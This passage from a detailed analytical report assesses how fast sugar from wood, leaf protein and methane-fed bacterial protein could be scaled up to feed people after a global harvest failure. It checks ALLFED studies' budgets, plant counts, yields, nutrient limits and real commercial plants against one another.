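The sugar study and the gas protein study each assign the entire $489 billion budget to one food, so adding their results together would count the same engineers and welders twice. If the two foods split the budget equally, each wave would have about 160 new sugar plants instead of 320, and 265 gas protein plants instead of 530.

Governments could also fund one food after the other. Converting all of the world's paper mills to make sugar, at $57 million each, would cost about $240 billion, or half a year's budget. If the mills were fully funded first, the first full wave of gas protein plants would open about 13 months after the decision to build instead of 7. That delay may be worth accepting because the mills would start producing sooner, but neither study includes it in its ramp-up curve.

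Leaf protein would probably compete for the same resources. *Global potential of integrated biorefineries for leaf protein and sugar* (Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2026) models plants that make both foods from crops such as alfalfa. In the trade article *Green leaves, global scale* (2026), Milne, who heads a leaf protein company, and García Martínez, ALLFED's research manager, say construction takes 86 to 90 weeks normally and 28 to 29 weeks around the clock, the same speed-up as in the earlier studies. Neither the study's abstract nor the article mentions a construction budget. Some limit must apply, since the plants supply only about 5% of the world's calories in the first year, and a shortage of leaves could be part of it. Whatever budget the study uses, leaf protein plants need builders and equipment makers too, so it would be unsafe to add their output to that of the other foods.

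The $489 billion may also buy fewer plants than ALLFED expects. Synonym's gas protein plant costs about $753 million, more than twice the $329 million in the study by García Martínez and colleagues for a plant of the same size. At Synonym's price, each wave would have fewer than half as many plants. Building enough to feed the US alone would cost about $530 billion, more than the $489 billion ALLFED budgets for the whole world for a year. The budget could be larger, since all manufacturers together invest about $2.7 trillion a year, and some could probably retrain and retool as the carmakers did.

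If a fast-growing automated industry had caused the harvest failures, the construction steps would be much the same, but the budget could be very different. ALLFED assumes that chemical, power, paper and brewing companies would drop their own projects to build food factories. In a nuclear winter, many of those projects would have lost their customers anyway. In an industrial boom, the same companies might have more orders than ever, and data centres also need chillers and electrical equipment. Synonym's delivery times include suppliers' existing backlogs, which a boom could lengthen unless robots added enough capacity to clear them.

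## Sugar from plant fibre and protein from leaves

Sugar from wood could be the first factory-made food to reach people, because paper mills already carry out many of the steps needed to turn wood into sugar. A mill could start producing sugar a little over 5 months after the decision to convert it, just before the world's 5.6 months of reserves ran out. Leaf protein would probably take longer, because very few factories make it today and they need a steady supply of fresh leaves.

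### How wood becomes sugar

Wood and straw usually consist of 40 to 50% cellulose, 25 to 30% hemicellulose and 15 to 20% lignin. Cellulose and hemicellulose are long chains of sugar molecules, and lignin is the tough material that holds them together. Human digestion can't break the chains, so a factory has to do it first:

1. Pretreatment: acid and heat turn the hemicellulose in chipped wood into soluble sugars and expose the cellulose.
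2. Enzymatic breakdown: in large warm tanks, enzymes called cellulases, which come from fungi, cut the cellulose into glucose.
3. Clean-up: filters take out the lignin and evaporators concentrate the sugar. The plant can burn the lignin for steam and electricity.

Sugar for people needs more careful clean-up than sugar for ethanol. Pretreatment can produce furfural, a toxic chemical that factories must remove. Leftover lignin and hemicellulose matter less, since people already eat both as dietary fibre. Food factories also have to take their equipment apart to clean it, though Throup and colleagues assume that governments would relax this standard in a severe catastrophe. They recommend food safety studies before anyone relies on the sugar.

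Edible sugar from plant fibre already exists, though most of the research has aimed at ethanol. When the US Department of Energy asked for information in 2016, 11 companies and institutions reported that they could make tonnes of such sugar a day, but only one described its product as edible. Renmatix and Comet Bio have since developed edible versions. Both companies keep their costs secret, so Throup and colleagues based their estimates on NREL's model of a processing plant, which uses an enzyme process similar to Comet Bio's and produces a sugar that NREL calls "imaginary".

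### What a paper mill already has

To find the best factories to convert, Throup and colleagues listed the $298 million of equipment in the model sugar plant and checked which items other kinds of factory already had. A paper mill of the same capacity has about 85% of it by value. Pulping is a kind of pretreatment, and mills also have a suitable boiler, evaporators and wastewater treatment. The remaining equipment would cost $46 million and is mostly for enzymatic breakdown and for making the enzymes.

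| Factory | Equipment already there | Largest items missing | Sugar per site (thousand tonnes a year) | Cost of converting one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mill | 85% | Enzymatic breakdown, enzyme production | 110 | $57 million |
| Sugarcane ethanol plant | 61% | Pretreatment, enzymatic breakdown | 560 | $405 million |
| Corn ethanol plant | 62% | Boiler, pretreatment | 620 | $780 million |
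| Brewery | 38% | Boiler, pretreatment | 40 | $108 million |

The 62% figure for corn ethanol plants seems to leave out a $69 million boiler that Throup and colleagues expect these plants to buy. With the boiler, the share falls below 40%, about the same as for a brewery. Their conversion costs include the boiler, so the mistake doesn't affect their timetable.

The 85% figure for paper mills is a best case because it is for a kraft mill, which cooks wood in strong chemicals. Other kinds of mill would get less sugar from the same wood. Throup and colleagues also assign zero cost to any equipment that looks suitable, though they admit that some of it would probably need upgrading. They worked from flow diagrams and cost lists, and no one had tried a conversion.

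### How much sugar in the first year

With mill conversions taking 19 weeks, Throup and colleagues estimate that sugar production would reach 28% of the world's calorie needs about 9 months after the catastrophe, far below the earlier estimate of 100% in a year. The sugar would be cheap, at about $0.82 per kilogram in the shops.

The 28% is a production rate. Because output starts late and at half speed, the mills would have supplied only about six weeks' worth of the world's food by the end of the first year.

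Even 28% is probably too high, because the study seems to count too many mills. Throup and colleagues estimate that the world has 4,257 mills, based on Europe's 891 mills and 20% market share, and that an average mill makes 234,300 tonnes of pulp a year. Together, those mills would make 1 billion tonnes a year, which equals the dry weight of all the wood the world cuts annually, including firewood and timber. Actual output of wood pulp is only around 200 million tonnes a year. The most likely explanation is that the average output is for mills that make pulp, while the count includes many that only turn pulp into paper.

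About 850 mills of the stated size would produce all the world's pulp. Converting all of them would supply between 5 and 6% of calories. Builders could then use the remaining money to convert ethanol plants, which would be short of corn and cane anyway. Converting all the ethanol plants in the study would add nearly 13%, bringing the total to about 18% around the end of the first year. Converting both would cost about $280 billion, which fits within the shared construction budget of $489 billion a year if other foods don't need too much of it.

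Throup and colleagues tested how their results would change if conversions cost 50% more or less than expected, and found that sugar would still supply a considerable share of calories within a year. However, this test didn't check whether they had used the right number of mills.

### Finding enough wood and enzymes

Providing everyone's calories as sugar would take about 4.7 billion tonnes of dry wood a year, if 36% of the wood's weight becomes sugar. The world cuts about 1 billion tonnes a year, enough for 21% of calories. Throup and colleagues mistakenly write in their main text that the sugar would need only 21% of the wood now cut. Richards cites yields of up to 50%, at which the same wood would provide nearly 30% of calories.

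Even a supply of 18% would use most of the wood that people now cut for building, paper and fuel. Forests hold plenty more, since meeting all calorie needs would take only about 0.5% of the world's plant matter each year. Harvesting and chipping that much wood would use about 1% of the world's liquid fuel. Finding enough loggers and machines and moving the wood to the factories would be harder, and Throup and colleagues don't model this. Straw and other crop residues could replace much of the wood until harvests failed.

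Enzymes could be scarcer than wood. In an appendix to the US study, Richards calculates that each tonne of sugar takes about 28 kg of the enzyme cellulase. Richards roughly estimates from market prices that the world makes 1.6 million tonnes of cellulase a year. Supplying 18% of the world's calories with this sugar would take about 10 million tonnes a year, roughly six times as much.

Throup and colleagues partly allow for this by including enzyme production in the cost of each conversion. But the fungi that make cellulase also need food. They turn glucose into cellulase at a yield of about 15%, so a factory that fed them its own sugar would lose nearly a fifth of its output. Feeding them cheaper material, such as crop residues, might avoid some of that loss.

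Factories could break down cellulose with acid instead of enzymes, but Richards finds that making all US calories this way would take 77 million tonnes of sulphuric acid a year, more than three times what the country produces. Expanding enzyme production looks easier, especially since breweries already have suitable tanks.

### The United States

Existing US cellulosic ethanol plants could supply sugar almost immediately, because they already make glucose and would only have to stop before fermenting it. But Richards estimates that this glucose would cover just 1.5% of the country's calories.

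Converting every US corn ethanol plant, paper mill and brewery would supply about 52% of the country's calories, or 45% after waste. This would take around 40% of the wood the US already cuts, but more than twice the cellulase it makes. Richards doubts that the country could convert every site, so the practical estimate is lower, at about three months' worth of food per year of production.

The 52% may be much too low. Richards seems to have multiplied the sugar yield that Throup and colleagues expect per tonne of *wood* by US output of *ethanol*. At the output they expect from each plant, US ethanol plants alone could make about 120 million tonnes of sugar a year, and 77 million would meet all of the country's calorie needs. The plants would need about as much wood as the country now cuts, and over 3 million tonnes of cellulase. Wood, enzymes and people's diets are therefore likely to limit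 the use of sugar before factory space does in a country with this many ethanol plants.

### How much sugar people can eat

The US Institute of Medicine has proposed limiting added sugar to 25% of a person's calories. Sugar now supplies about 11% of the world's calories. It provides only energy, so eating more of it leaves less room for food with protein, fat and vitamins.

How much sugar people can eat depends on the rest of their diet. Richards calculates that someone living on US corn, soybeans and wheat could get about 45% of their calories from sugar before protein or fat fell below the recommended minimum, though they would lack enough of several vitamins and minerals. If the other food is gas-fed bacteria, the limit is about 34%, because the bacterial powder contains little fat. Richards notes that the Hadza, a people in Africa who eat a lot of honey, get up to 30% of their calories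 from sugar.

This limit would hardly matter in the first months of a famine, since people can exceed 25% for a while and still be far better off than if they starved. It would matter more in later years. If the world kept to 25%, sugar could meet at most a quarter of its calorie needs, however many factories it built. Factories could use surplus sugar to grow edible fungi or bacteria, which contain protein, but some of the calories would be lost in the conversion.

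### Making sugar in a kitchen

Survivors without factories would find it much harder to make sugar. Siva and Anderson (2024), in *Nonindustrial pretreatment and enzymes can yield sufficient calories from lignocellulosic biomass*, tested whether household equipment would be enough. They dried willow chips and ground them in a kitchen blender. After 24 minutes, the particles were about as fine as those from a laboratory mill.

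They then tried to get glucose from finely ground willow by soaking it in hot water, pressure-cooking it, microwaving it, and treating it with vinegar or baking soda. None of these methods turned even 1% of the wood into glucose. Adding a commercial enzyme mixture and keeping the wood at 50°C for three days raised the yield to 2–8%. The highest yield, 28%, came from soaking the wood in sodium hydroxide (lye), pressure-cooking it, and adding the enzymes in a solution that kept the acidity right.

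At that yield, 1.4 kg of dry wood a day would give an adult 385 grams of carbohydrate, the amount that Siva and Anderson estimate a moderately active person needs in freezing weather. That provides about 1,500 kcal; a full 2,100 kcal would take nearly 1.9 kg of wood.

The experiment is encouraging about the wood but much less so about the enzymes. Siva and Anderson used factory-made enzymes, and simpler ones from three kinds of fungus produced only 61 to 86% as much glucose from willow. They conclude that households probably couldn't make enough enzyme, though a community might. The process also takes nearly six times as much energy as the sugar contains, mostly to make the chemicals and enzymes. They tested samples of half a gram or less and measured the glucose, so they didn't have to make anything fit to eat. A small group of survivors could easily gather the wood, but to live on it they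 would need a skilled microbiologist or a large stock of enzymes.

### Pressing protein out of leaves

Leaf protein is simpler to make. In the commercial alfalfa process that Nutrition Insight describes, a press separates the plants into fibre and green juice. Steam at about 85°C then makes the protein in the juice clump together, much as egg white sets in a pan. A centrifuge separates the clumps from the liquid, and a dryer turns them into powder. The heat also kills bacteria and destroys a substance in the leaves that interferes with protein digestion.

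*Coupling the benefits of grassland crops and green biorefining* (Joergensen, 2022) reports recovering up to 40% of the protein in grassland crops, in a concentrate that is about 50% protein. Some of the remaining protein stays in the pressed fibre, which cattle can eat.

The fibre can also be turned into sugar, as in the combined processing plants that Martínez and colleagues modelled. Microbes fed on this sugar could then produce more protein. Alfalfa grown on good land and used for both leaf and microbial protein could yield up to 4 tonnes of protein per hectare a year, about twice as much as record soybean crops, according to Milne and García Martínez.

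These combined factories take about as long to build as new sugar factories and would supply only about 5% of the world's calories in the first year. But Martínez and colleagues estimate that if builders concentrated on leaf protein alone, the factories could meet all of the world's protein needs and around a fifth of its calorie needs within two years.

Based on these results, leaf protein is a poor food source for the first year but a useful complement to sugar after that. The two foods would probably still have to share some sites, since Milne and García Martínez suggest using old paper mills to reduce the cost of the sugar section.

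### Growing enough leaves

Supplying all the world's protein from leaves would take roughly 2.3 billion tonnes of dry alfalfa, or a similar crop, each year. At 60 grams a day, 8.3 billion people need about 180 million tonnes of protein a year. Dry alfalfa is around 20% protein, and the estimate assumes that factories recover 40% of that.

The land to grow leaf crops exists, but most of it grows other things now, and much of it feeds livestock. Martínez and colleagues modelled crop growth on the world's grasslands, and Milne and García Martínez put the potential harvest of alfalfa, clover and similar plants at 22 billion tonnes a year in today's climate. Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that meeting protein needs from grassland in an extreme nuclear winter would require several times the world's current production of these plants.

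Sowing would therefore have to start as early as factory construction. Alfalfa typically takes two to three months from sowing to its first cutting and reaches full yield in its second year. Farmers would also need several times the usual amount of seed, and growing the extra seed could take another season. Once established, alfalfa is easier to grow than most crops because it regrows after each cutting and needs no nitrogen fertiliser. However, it has to be grown near the factory because the protein in cut leaves starts to break down before they reach the press.

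The harvest estimate is also the part that applies least well to disruption caused by industry. Martínez and colleagues modelled today's climate and a nuclear winter, but not a planet that industry had overheated or one where it had taken over the pasture. In either case, it would be unwise to count on the 22 billion tonnes, and even a finished press would be useless without leaves to process.

### Taste, safety and today's factories

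Unrefined leaf protein tastes bitter and grassy. Hungry people would probably put up with that, but no one knows how well large populations would do if they ate it as their main source of protein. Alfalfa protein has been sold in Europe as a food supplement since regulators approved it in 2009, at up to 10 grams a day, according to Hansen, whose doctoral thesis is about alfalfa. Getting all of one's protein from a powder that is 50% protein would take about 120 grams a day, 12 times that limit.

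The existing leaf protein industry is small and makes mostly animal feed. Joergensen describes Denmark's first industrial-scale plants, which produce feed and energy from grassland crops, and reports that pigs and poultry grow as well on the protein as on soybean meal. The best-known producer of leaf protein for people is Leaft Foods in New Zealand, which Milne heads. *Leaft Foods cracks century-old challenge to unlock Rubisco protein at scale* (2025), in Protein Production Technology, reports that the company can extract rubisco, the main protein in green leaves, at commercial scale without damaging its structure. Undamaged rubisco is a better ingredient for ordinary food companies, but in a famine its structure would matter much less than the amount produced.

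Project Drawdown's *Deploy Leaf Protein Concentrates*, updated in September 2026, rates the technology as promising but "not ready at scale". University of Canterbury's *Could Leaves Help Feed Humanity After Disaster?* describes Denkenberger's work there, on both leaf protein and sugar from the leftover fibre, as research into what might be possible. Expanding from a handful of processing plants to the world's entire protein supply in two years would therefore mean building a new industry almost from nothing. Sugar has a clear advantage because the mills and ethanol plants already exist.

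### Leaves from trees

If there weren't enough alfalfa, people might turn to tree leaves. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* (Pearce, Khaksari and Denkenberger, 2019) suggests that leaves killed by a sudden catastrophe could help feed people after stored food runs out, at about six months, and before other resilient foods become available, at about a year. The leaves would have to die while still green, because trees draw nutrients back out of leaves before shedding them, which makes ordinary leaf litter much less nutritious.

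Leaf concentrate could be poisonous, so Pearce and colleagues tested it on the red maple, the most common tree in the United States, whose leaves are toxic to horses. They blended the leaves, boiled them in cheesecloth for five minutes and skimmed off the concentrate. They then ran it through a mass spectrometer, which identifies chemicals by their mass, and checked the matches against a European database of food hazards.

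Eight listed chemicals passed all the checks, but most were not especially alarming. Three were amino acids that people eat every day in protein, one was citric acid, and another was naringin, which makes grapefruit bitter. Coumarin was the most worrying. It can damage the liver, and US regulators banned it as a food additive in 1954.

Pearce and colleagues conclude that red maple remains a possible food because the chemicals pose little risk unless people eat a lot of them. This is only limited reassurance, since people would want to eat a lot of a famine food. In their later sugar study, Throup and colleagues recommend only small quantities of leaf concentrate, as a source of vitamins and minerals. The test also covered only one of more than 800 species in the US and could detect only hazards already listed in the database.

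The yield is also low, at about 8% of the leaves' dry weight and less with household methods, so making half a kilogram of concentrate would take more than 6 kg of dry leaves. Tree leaves could add variety and nutrients to a diet of sugar and stored grain, but they couldn't replace much of the grain.

### If grassland and forests die

Leaf protein would fail first, because its factories need fresh leaves several times a year. If grassland and forests died, the factories would get one last harvest at best. Workers would have to collect it before it rotted, while builders were still finishing the first factories. Any protein powder made from that harvest would keep.

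Sugar production could continue for much longer, because wood rots slowly and trees hold about 70% of plant matter on land. Richards estimates that the world's trees total about 315 billion tonnes. Using 4.7 billion tonnes a year would supply everyone's calories for about 65 years, or several times longer if sugar made up only a quarter of the diet. Decay and fire would destroy some of the wood first, and dead forests burn easily. But even a small fraction of the wood would feed people for longer than any stockpile of grain.

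Dead forests could therefore still provide calories if the wood survived, but they would not provide protein unless people used some of the sugar to grow microbes. Heat could kill a forest and leave most of the trunks standing, but an industry that cleared the land or burned the trees for fuel would destroy the wood needed for sugar as well as the leaves.

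## Single-cell protein from natural gas

Bacteria that feed on methane could supply protein even if every plant on land died, because they need only gas, oxygen, ammonia and a few minerals. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that the bacteria could meet only about 2% of the world's calorie needs at the end of the first year, but all of its protein needs within 2.5 to 4.5 years. That would take 243 to 388 million tonnes of bacterial powder a year. The best-known factory, in China, was designed to make 20,000 tonnes a year and had stopped production by mid-2026.

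### How gas becomes powder

The estimates are for *Methylococcus capsulatus*, a bacterium that gets both its energy and its carbon from methane. García Martínez and colleagues summarise its growth in one reaction, where CH₁.₈O₀.₅N₀.₂ stands for the average make-up of a bacterial cell:

CH₄ + 1.453 O₂ + 0.104 NH₃ → 0.521 CH₁.₈O₀.₅N₀.₂ + 0.479 CO₂ + 1.687 H₂O

About half of the carbon in the methane ends up in new cells, and the rest leaves as carbon dioxide. Producing a kilogram of dry bacteria takes 1.25 kg of methane, 3.6 kg of oxygen and 0.14 kg of ammonia. Real reactors need more gas because 10 to 20% of it passes through unused.

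Getting from the reactor to powder takes several steps:

1. Fermentation: operators continuously feed gas, oxygen, ammonia and minerals into a tank of water and bacteria, and draw off broth. The broth is only 1 to 3% bacteria.
2. Heat treatment: warming the broth to 60–70°C activates enzymes inside the cells that break down nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). The fragments leak out into the water.
3. Dewatering: centrifuges remove most of the water, and the nucleic acids with it.
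4. Homogenisation: a machine breaks the cells open so that people can digest them.
5. Drying: a spray dryer turns the remaining paste, which is still about 80% water, into powder.

Drying alone takes 5.8 kWh per kilogram, almost as much energy as burning the powder would release. Including the gas the bacteria consume, the whole process takes 31 to 42 kWh per kilogram, and only 15 to 20% of that energy ends up in the food.

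### How much people can safely eat

Nucleic acids make up 8 to 12% of the dry weight of these bacteria. The human body turns them into uric acid, which can cause gout and kidney stones. The recommended maximum for adults is 4 grams of nucleic acids a day. Fish and pigs don't have this problem, so animal feed producers can skip the heat treatment.

Copper and protein also set limits. The table below shows how much powder an adult could eat before reaching each one. The copper, protein and calorie contents are those that Richards gives for the powder made by the Danish company Unibio, and the nucleic acid levels are those that García Martínez and colleagues use:

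| What sets the limit | Daily maximum | Powder per day | Share of 2,100 kcal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleic acids, untreated powder (9%) | 4 g | 44 g | 8% |
| Copper | 10 mg | 107 g | 20% |
| Nucleic acids, treated powder (2%) | 4 g | 200 g | 38% |
| Protein | about 187 g | about 260 g | 49% |

After heat treatment, the 86 grams of powder a day that would cover an adult's protein needs is within every nucleic acid limit. Living on the powder alone would take about 527 grams a day, which exceeds all of them. Richards calculates that the powder's nucleic acid content would then have to fall to about 0.7%. Unibio says it can reduce the content to below 1%.

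Some of these limits may be too cautious. Nobody has studied intakes of nucleic acids above 4 grams a day. The evidence on copper is mixed, and at least one related bacterium contains very little of it. But the powder also lacks vitamin C and has little or none of the essential omega-3 and omega-6 fats. Factories already make vitamin C from glucose, and the US stores enough sugar to make it for about 40 years. Omega-3 is harder to supply because US soybean stocks in September hold only about six weeks' worth.

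People have less experience eating these bacteria than eating Quorn, a fungus-based meat substitute that has been sold for decades. In 2022, García Martínez and colleagues knew of no public study of how well humans absorb the nutrients in bacterial protein, though fish digest it well. They recommend making only enough to cover protein needs and getting the remaining calories from foods that can be scaled up faster.

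### What the world could make in the first year

García Martínez and colleagues estimate that, with round-the-clock construction and a budget of $489 billion a year, the powder could supply 7 to 11% of the world's protein at the end of the first year. The range is wide because the powder could contain 50 to 80% protein.

This figure looks worse than it is because the year ends just before the first wave of plants reaches full output. But it is a production rate, and over the whole first year the plants would have made only about three days' worth of the world's food.

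Later waves would bring production up to the world's full protein needs after 3.5 years by the best estimate, with a range from 2.5 years if the powder were 80% protein to 4.5 years if it were 50%. Supplying all of the world's calories would take about 10 years. Denkenberger and Pearce had roughly estimated 6 months in 2015, so ALLFED's more detailed work has again produced a much slower schedule.

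If money, equipment and workers were unlimited, builders could put up enough plants in a single wave to supply everyone's calories. The plants would cost $6.1 trillion and reach full output after about 13 months. García Martínez and colleagues point out that the world spends about $12 trillion a year on construction. But most of that goes on projects such as houses and roads, and the people who build them can't quickly switch to making centrifuges and pressurised tanks. The 13 months is best read as the time one plant would take if nothing delayed it.

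The calorie figures are probably also too high. García Martínez and colleagues count 22 megajoules per kilogram, or about 5,260 kcal, while Richards uses Unibio's figure of 3,982 kcal. At the usual 4 kcal per gram of protein and 9 per gram of fat, a kilogram of this powder has about 3,700 kcal, plus a little from carbohydrate, which supports the lower figure. The higher one is probably the heat the powder releases when burned, not all of which the body can use. With the lower figure, 2% of the world's calories becomes about 1.5%, and enough powder to meet a person's protein needs supplies 16% of their calories instead of 21%.

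Even the 1.5% figure assumes that organising takes no longer than the 4 weeks ALLFED allows. Richards estimates that plants would take 22 to 29 months to complete, even with emergency measures. If so, there would probably be no protein powder in the first year unless some plants already existed.

### Gas, electricity and ammonia

Raw materials look less of a constraint than construction. The two studies set different targets, since García Martínez and colleagues calculate the inputs for all of the world's *protein* and Richards calculates them for all US *calories*:

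| | World's protein needs | US calorie needs |
|---|---|---|
| Powder per year | 243–388 million tonnes | 73 million tonnes |
| Natural gas | 12.5–25% of world output | 16% of US output |
| Electricity | 4.5–7.5% of world use | 6% of US output |
| Ammonia | 26% of world output | 315% of US output |

The table's global gas figure covers only what the bacteria consume. Heat for drying would take another 3 to 4% of the world's gas output, or 2 to 3% of its coal output.

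Oil and gas companies burn off or vent about 150 billion cubic metres of natural gas a year and pump another 450 billion back into wells. Together, these volumes would cover 56 to 100% of the gas needed to make enough protein for the whole world. Using this gas would leave more of the ordinary supply for heating and power, but many plants would have to be at remote oil fields, where electricity and ammonia may be harder to get.

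The world may not produce enough gas for everyone to live on the powder. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that meeting all of the world's calorie needs this way could take up to 97% of its gas output. If the powder contains only 3,982 kcal per kilogram, that rises to about 128%. The US could meet its own needs with 16% of its output because it produces around a quarter of the world's gas and has 4% of its people. Richards estimates that US gas reserves could feed the country's current population for more than five centuries.

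Chillers, which remove the heat that bacteria give off as they grow, account for about 55% of a plant's electricity use. Richards first calculated from published figures that feeding the US would take 19% of the country's electricity. The estimate fell to 6% when the engineers at Synonym Bio modelled more efficient chillers. Chillers are also among the items in shortest supply, so builders might have to accept less efficient ones, which would use more electricity.

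Ammonia could be a bigger problem than the global study by García Martínez and colleagues suggests. They assume that the bacteria take up almost all of it, while Richards's figures imply about 61%. At that rate, making the world's protein would take around 43% of its ammonia, not 26%. Richards finds that the US would have to triple its output of pure ammonia or use other nitrogen fertilisers, and that all of its nitrogen fertiliser would be enough for only 93% of the powder. A powder with less protein would need less nitrogen and be healthier as a main food.

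After a nuclear winter, farmers would need little fertiliser, so most of the world's ammonia would be available for growing bacteria. This assumption is less suited to a slow decline in harvests caused by industry, because farmers would still want fertiliser for as long as they had crops to save. Taking it away early would make harvests fall faster.

### Why the US result looks so much better

Richards thinks 704 plants could feed the whole US, perhaps before its stored food ran out. They would cost about $530 billion, or 1.9% of US GDP. Building them would use 1.4 million tonnes of stainless steel, about half of what the US makes in a year. The country mines too little nickel and chromium for that much steel, but it already recycles enough old stainless steel to cover the need.

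The two studies assume construction on a fairly similar scale, although this result seems to contradict a global estimate of 2% after a year. In García Martínez and colleagues' scenario, about 530 plants open worldwide within the first year and nearly 1,600 within 22 months, each almost the same size as those Richards describes. The first two waves would make more than enough powder to feed the 332 million people in the US, but only a small share of what 7.8 billion people worldwide would need. Richards can also allow 22 months or more because the US has so much grain, while world reserves last less than half a year.

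The other difference is that Richards sets no limit on spending, while ALLFED limits it to $489 billion a year. If Richards had limited spending to what related industries normally invest, the US would probably have failed the test. All US manufacturers together invest about $179 billion a year, so even if they spent all of it on these plants, they would need about three years to pay for them.

The US result therefore depends on a much greater mobilisation of industry than ALLFED assumes for the world. Other foods would reduce the number of plants needed. If sugar from wood supplied a third of the calories, about the most that fits with a diet of bacterial powder, the country would need around 470 plants instead of 704.

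### Commercial plants in 2025 and 2026

As of the end of 2026, the Finnish company Solar Foods feeds its bacteria hydrogen and carbon dioxide instead of methane.

| Plant | Gas | Capacity (tonnes a year) | Status | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calysseo, Chongqing, China | Methane | 20,000 by design | Production halted | Fish feed, pet food |
| Unibio and SIIG, Jubail, Saudi Arabia | Methane | 50,000 planned | Commercial output due in 2028 | Animal feed |
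| Solar Foods, Factory 01, Finland | Hydrogen | 160, rising to 230 | Running | Human food |
| Solar Foods, Factory 02, Finland | Hydrogen | 3,200 in its first phase | Awaiting an investment decision | Human food |

The Chongqing plant is the best real-world test of the ramp-up estimates. It belongs to Calysseo, a joint venture between the US company Calysta and the feed producer Adisseo. Work on the site began in January 2021, according to Saving Seafood (2021). About 21 months later, in October 2022, Adisseo announced in *New era of food security beckons* (2022) that the plant had been switched on. ALLFED's method gives 87 weeks, or 20 months, to build a plant five times the size at normal speed, so its construction estimate looks reasonable.

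ALLFED allows about 5 months at half output for start-up, but the Chongqing plant had still not reached its design capacity more than three and a half years after it opened. Part of the delay was regulatory, since China didn't approve the product for fish feed until February 2024. The plant also had technical problems. Protein Production Technology's *Adisseo declines to renew Calysseo shareholder loan as FeedKind plant remains suspended* (2026) reports that the plant was shut for upgrades it needed to reach full capacity, and that Adisseo had stopped funding it.

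Calysta's co-founder Alan Shaw says in AgFunderNews' *Calysta hires new CEO, seeks new capital* that the fermentation works at full productivity and that the bottleneck is in downstream processing, which turns the broth into powder. He also says the plant has shipped thousands of tonnes since 2024. It can't have sold much in 2025, when its revenue was $710,000. At the wholesale prices that García Martínez and colleagues estimate for normal times, that revenue corresponds to roughly 400 to 900 tonnes, less than 5% of a year's output at full capacity.

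One troubled plant is limited evidence. Calysseo was short of money and had to compete with fishmeal on price, and neither problem would matter much in a famine, when governments would pay for repairs. However, a famine programme would open hundreds of plants of the same new design within months of each other, so any design fault in the dryers or centrifuges would affect all of them at once.

New dryers would be scarce as well. García Martínez and colleagues suggest that reusing the dryers, buildings and utilities of cheese powder and fertiliser factories could save over 40% of the cost of a plant, but they doubt that such specialised equipment would be easy to reuse. They also overestimate how much of it exists, putting the capacity for cheese powder at 93 million tonnes a year, several times the weight of all the cheese the world makes.

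Unibio's Saudi project is the next large test. Zawya reports that it will cost $373 million, with construction due to start in the second half of 2026 and finish a year later, followed by a six-month pilot run. That construction time would be quick for a project at normal speed, but it will follow about three years of preparation. Unibio began working with its Saudi partner, SIIG, in 2023, according to AgFunderNews' *Unibio plans ‘world’s largest single-cell protein plant’ in Saudi Arabia*. The partners hope to later expand the plant to more than 300,000 tonnes a year.

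The Saudi plant's price comes to about $7,500 per tonne of yearly capacity, close to Synonym's estimate of $7,200 and more than twice the $3,300 that García Martínez and colleagues assume. A smaller plant should cost somewhat more per tonne, but the Saudi figure still suggests that Synonym's estimate is more accurate.

Past industry gives more reason for optimism about size, because companies have run plants roughly as large as both studies assume, though not on methane. Richards notes that Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain had a plant that could make up to 75,000 tonnes of bacterial protein a year from methanol, and that some Soviet plants made about 100,000 tonnes from petroleum waxes. Adisseo (2022) hoped to have a methane-fed plant of 100,000 tonnes running in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026. By 2026, its joint venture couldn't pay for upgrades to the much smaller plant in Chongqing.

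The hydrogen-fed product is further along in gaining approval for human food. AgFunderNews' *Solar Foods wins $89.2m backing for ‘protein from air’ factory* reports that Singapore has approved Solein, the company's powder, and that Solar Foods has itself declared it safe in the US, as the rules there allow. In November 2026, the European Food Safety Authority found it safe under the proposed conditions of use. Protein Report's *21st.BIO seeks EU clearance for microbial milk protein* (2026) reports that the European Commission is expected to vote on it within seven to nine months. Britain has been slower. Solar Foods applied there in November 2021, but the ACNFP, which advises on new foods, did not review the application until February 2025, when it asked for more information.

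Governments could waive these procedures in a famine, so the approvals matter more as evidence that people can eat bacterial protein safely. That evidence applies only partly to protein made from methane, which comes from a different bacterium. Unibio has approval for animal feed and describes human food as a later market.

Protein made from hydrogen would be slower to scale up than protein made from natural gas, because it would also require building expensive hydrogen plants, while gas wells and pipelines already exist. Solar Foods' plans are small. Factory 02 would bring the company's capacity to 6,400 tonnes a year, according to the City of Lappeenranta, where the factory would be built.

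Chongqing at full capacity and the first phase of the Saudi plant would together make 70,000 tonnes a year, or 0.02 to 0.03% of the amount needed to supply all the world's protein. Supplying all of it would require 12,000 to 19,000 plants the size of Chongqing. Starting from one such plant, the industry would have to double in size about 14 times.

A few working plants would matter far more for preventing extinction. At full capacity, the Chongqing plant's powder would contain enough calories for about 90,000 people, or enough protein for around 500,000. Those people would also need other foods, and the plant would have to add heat treatment to make its feed safe as a staple for humans. But even one plant could make a large difference to a surviving group if it kept running.

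### What has to keep running

The bacteria consume methane from wells, oxygen from air and nitrogen from ammonia, which factories usually make from natural gas too. None of their inputs comes from recent plant growth, so drought, crop disease and loss of farmland wouldn't directly affect the supply.

A gas plant would depend on many industries working at the same time. It needs gas wells, pipelines, an ammonia supply, mineral salts and about 50 megawatts of electricity, much of it to separate oxygen from air and cool the tanks. It also needs spare parts, and two experts told Richards that sensors for temperature, acidity and gas levels could become scarce if the US lost access to trade. A sugar mill could get through a short supply interruption by using stored logs, but a gas plant would stop almost as soon as it lost gas or electricity.

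Extreme heat would make these plants harder to run, though it wouldn't damage the natural gas they use as feedstock. Chillers use more electricity when the surrounding air and water are warmer, and this electricity would be the main cost to rise if waste heat had caused the crop failure. Bacteria that grow at higher temperatures would need less cooling, but someone would have to develop a strain that also grew fast and was safe to eat.

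Survivors who had lost control of gas, steel and power to an automated industry would have few ways to make the powder themselves. García Martínez and colleagues suggest that a household or village could use air instead of pure oxygen, let the bacteria settle in trays in a refrigerator and boil the resulting paste. But they consider this less realistic than large plants, because the process needs careful control and a small group would struggle to get the right bacteria and nutrients. The group would also need its own methane. It could use biogas from rotting plants or sewage, but much of that would eventually run out after a complete loss of vegetation.

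## Seaweed farming

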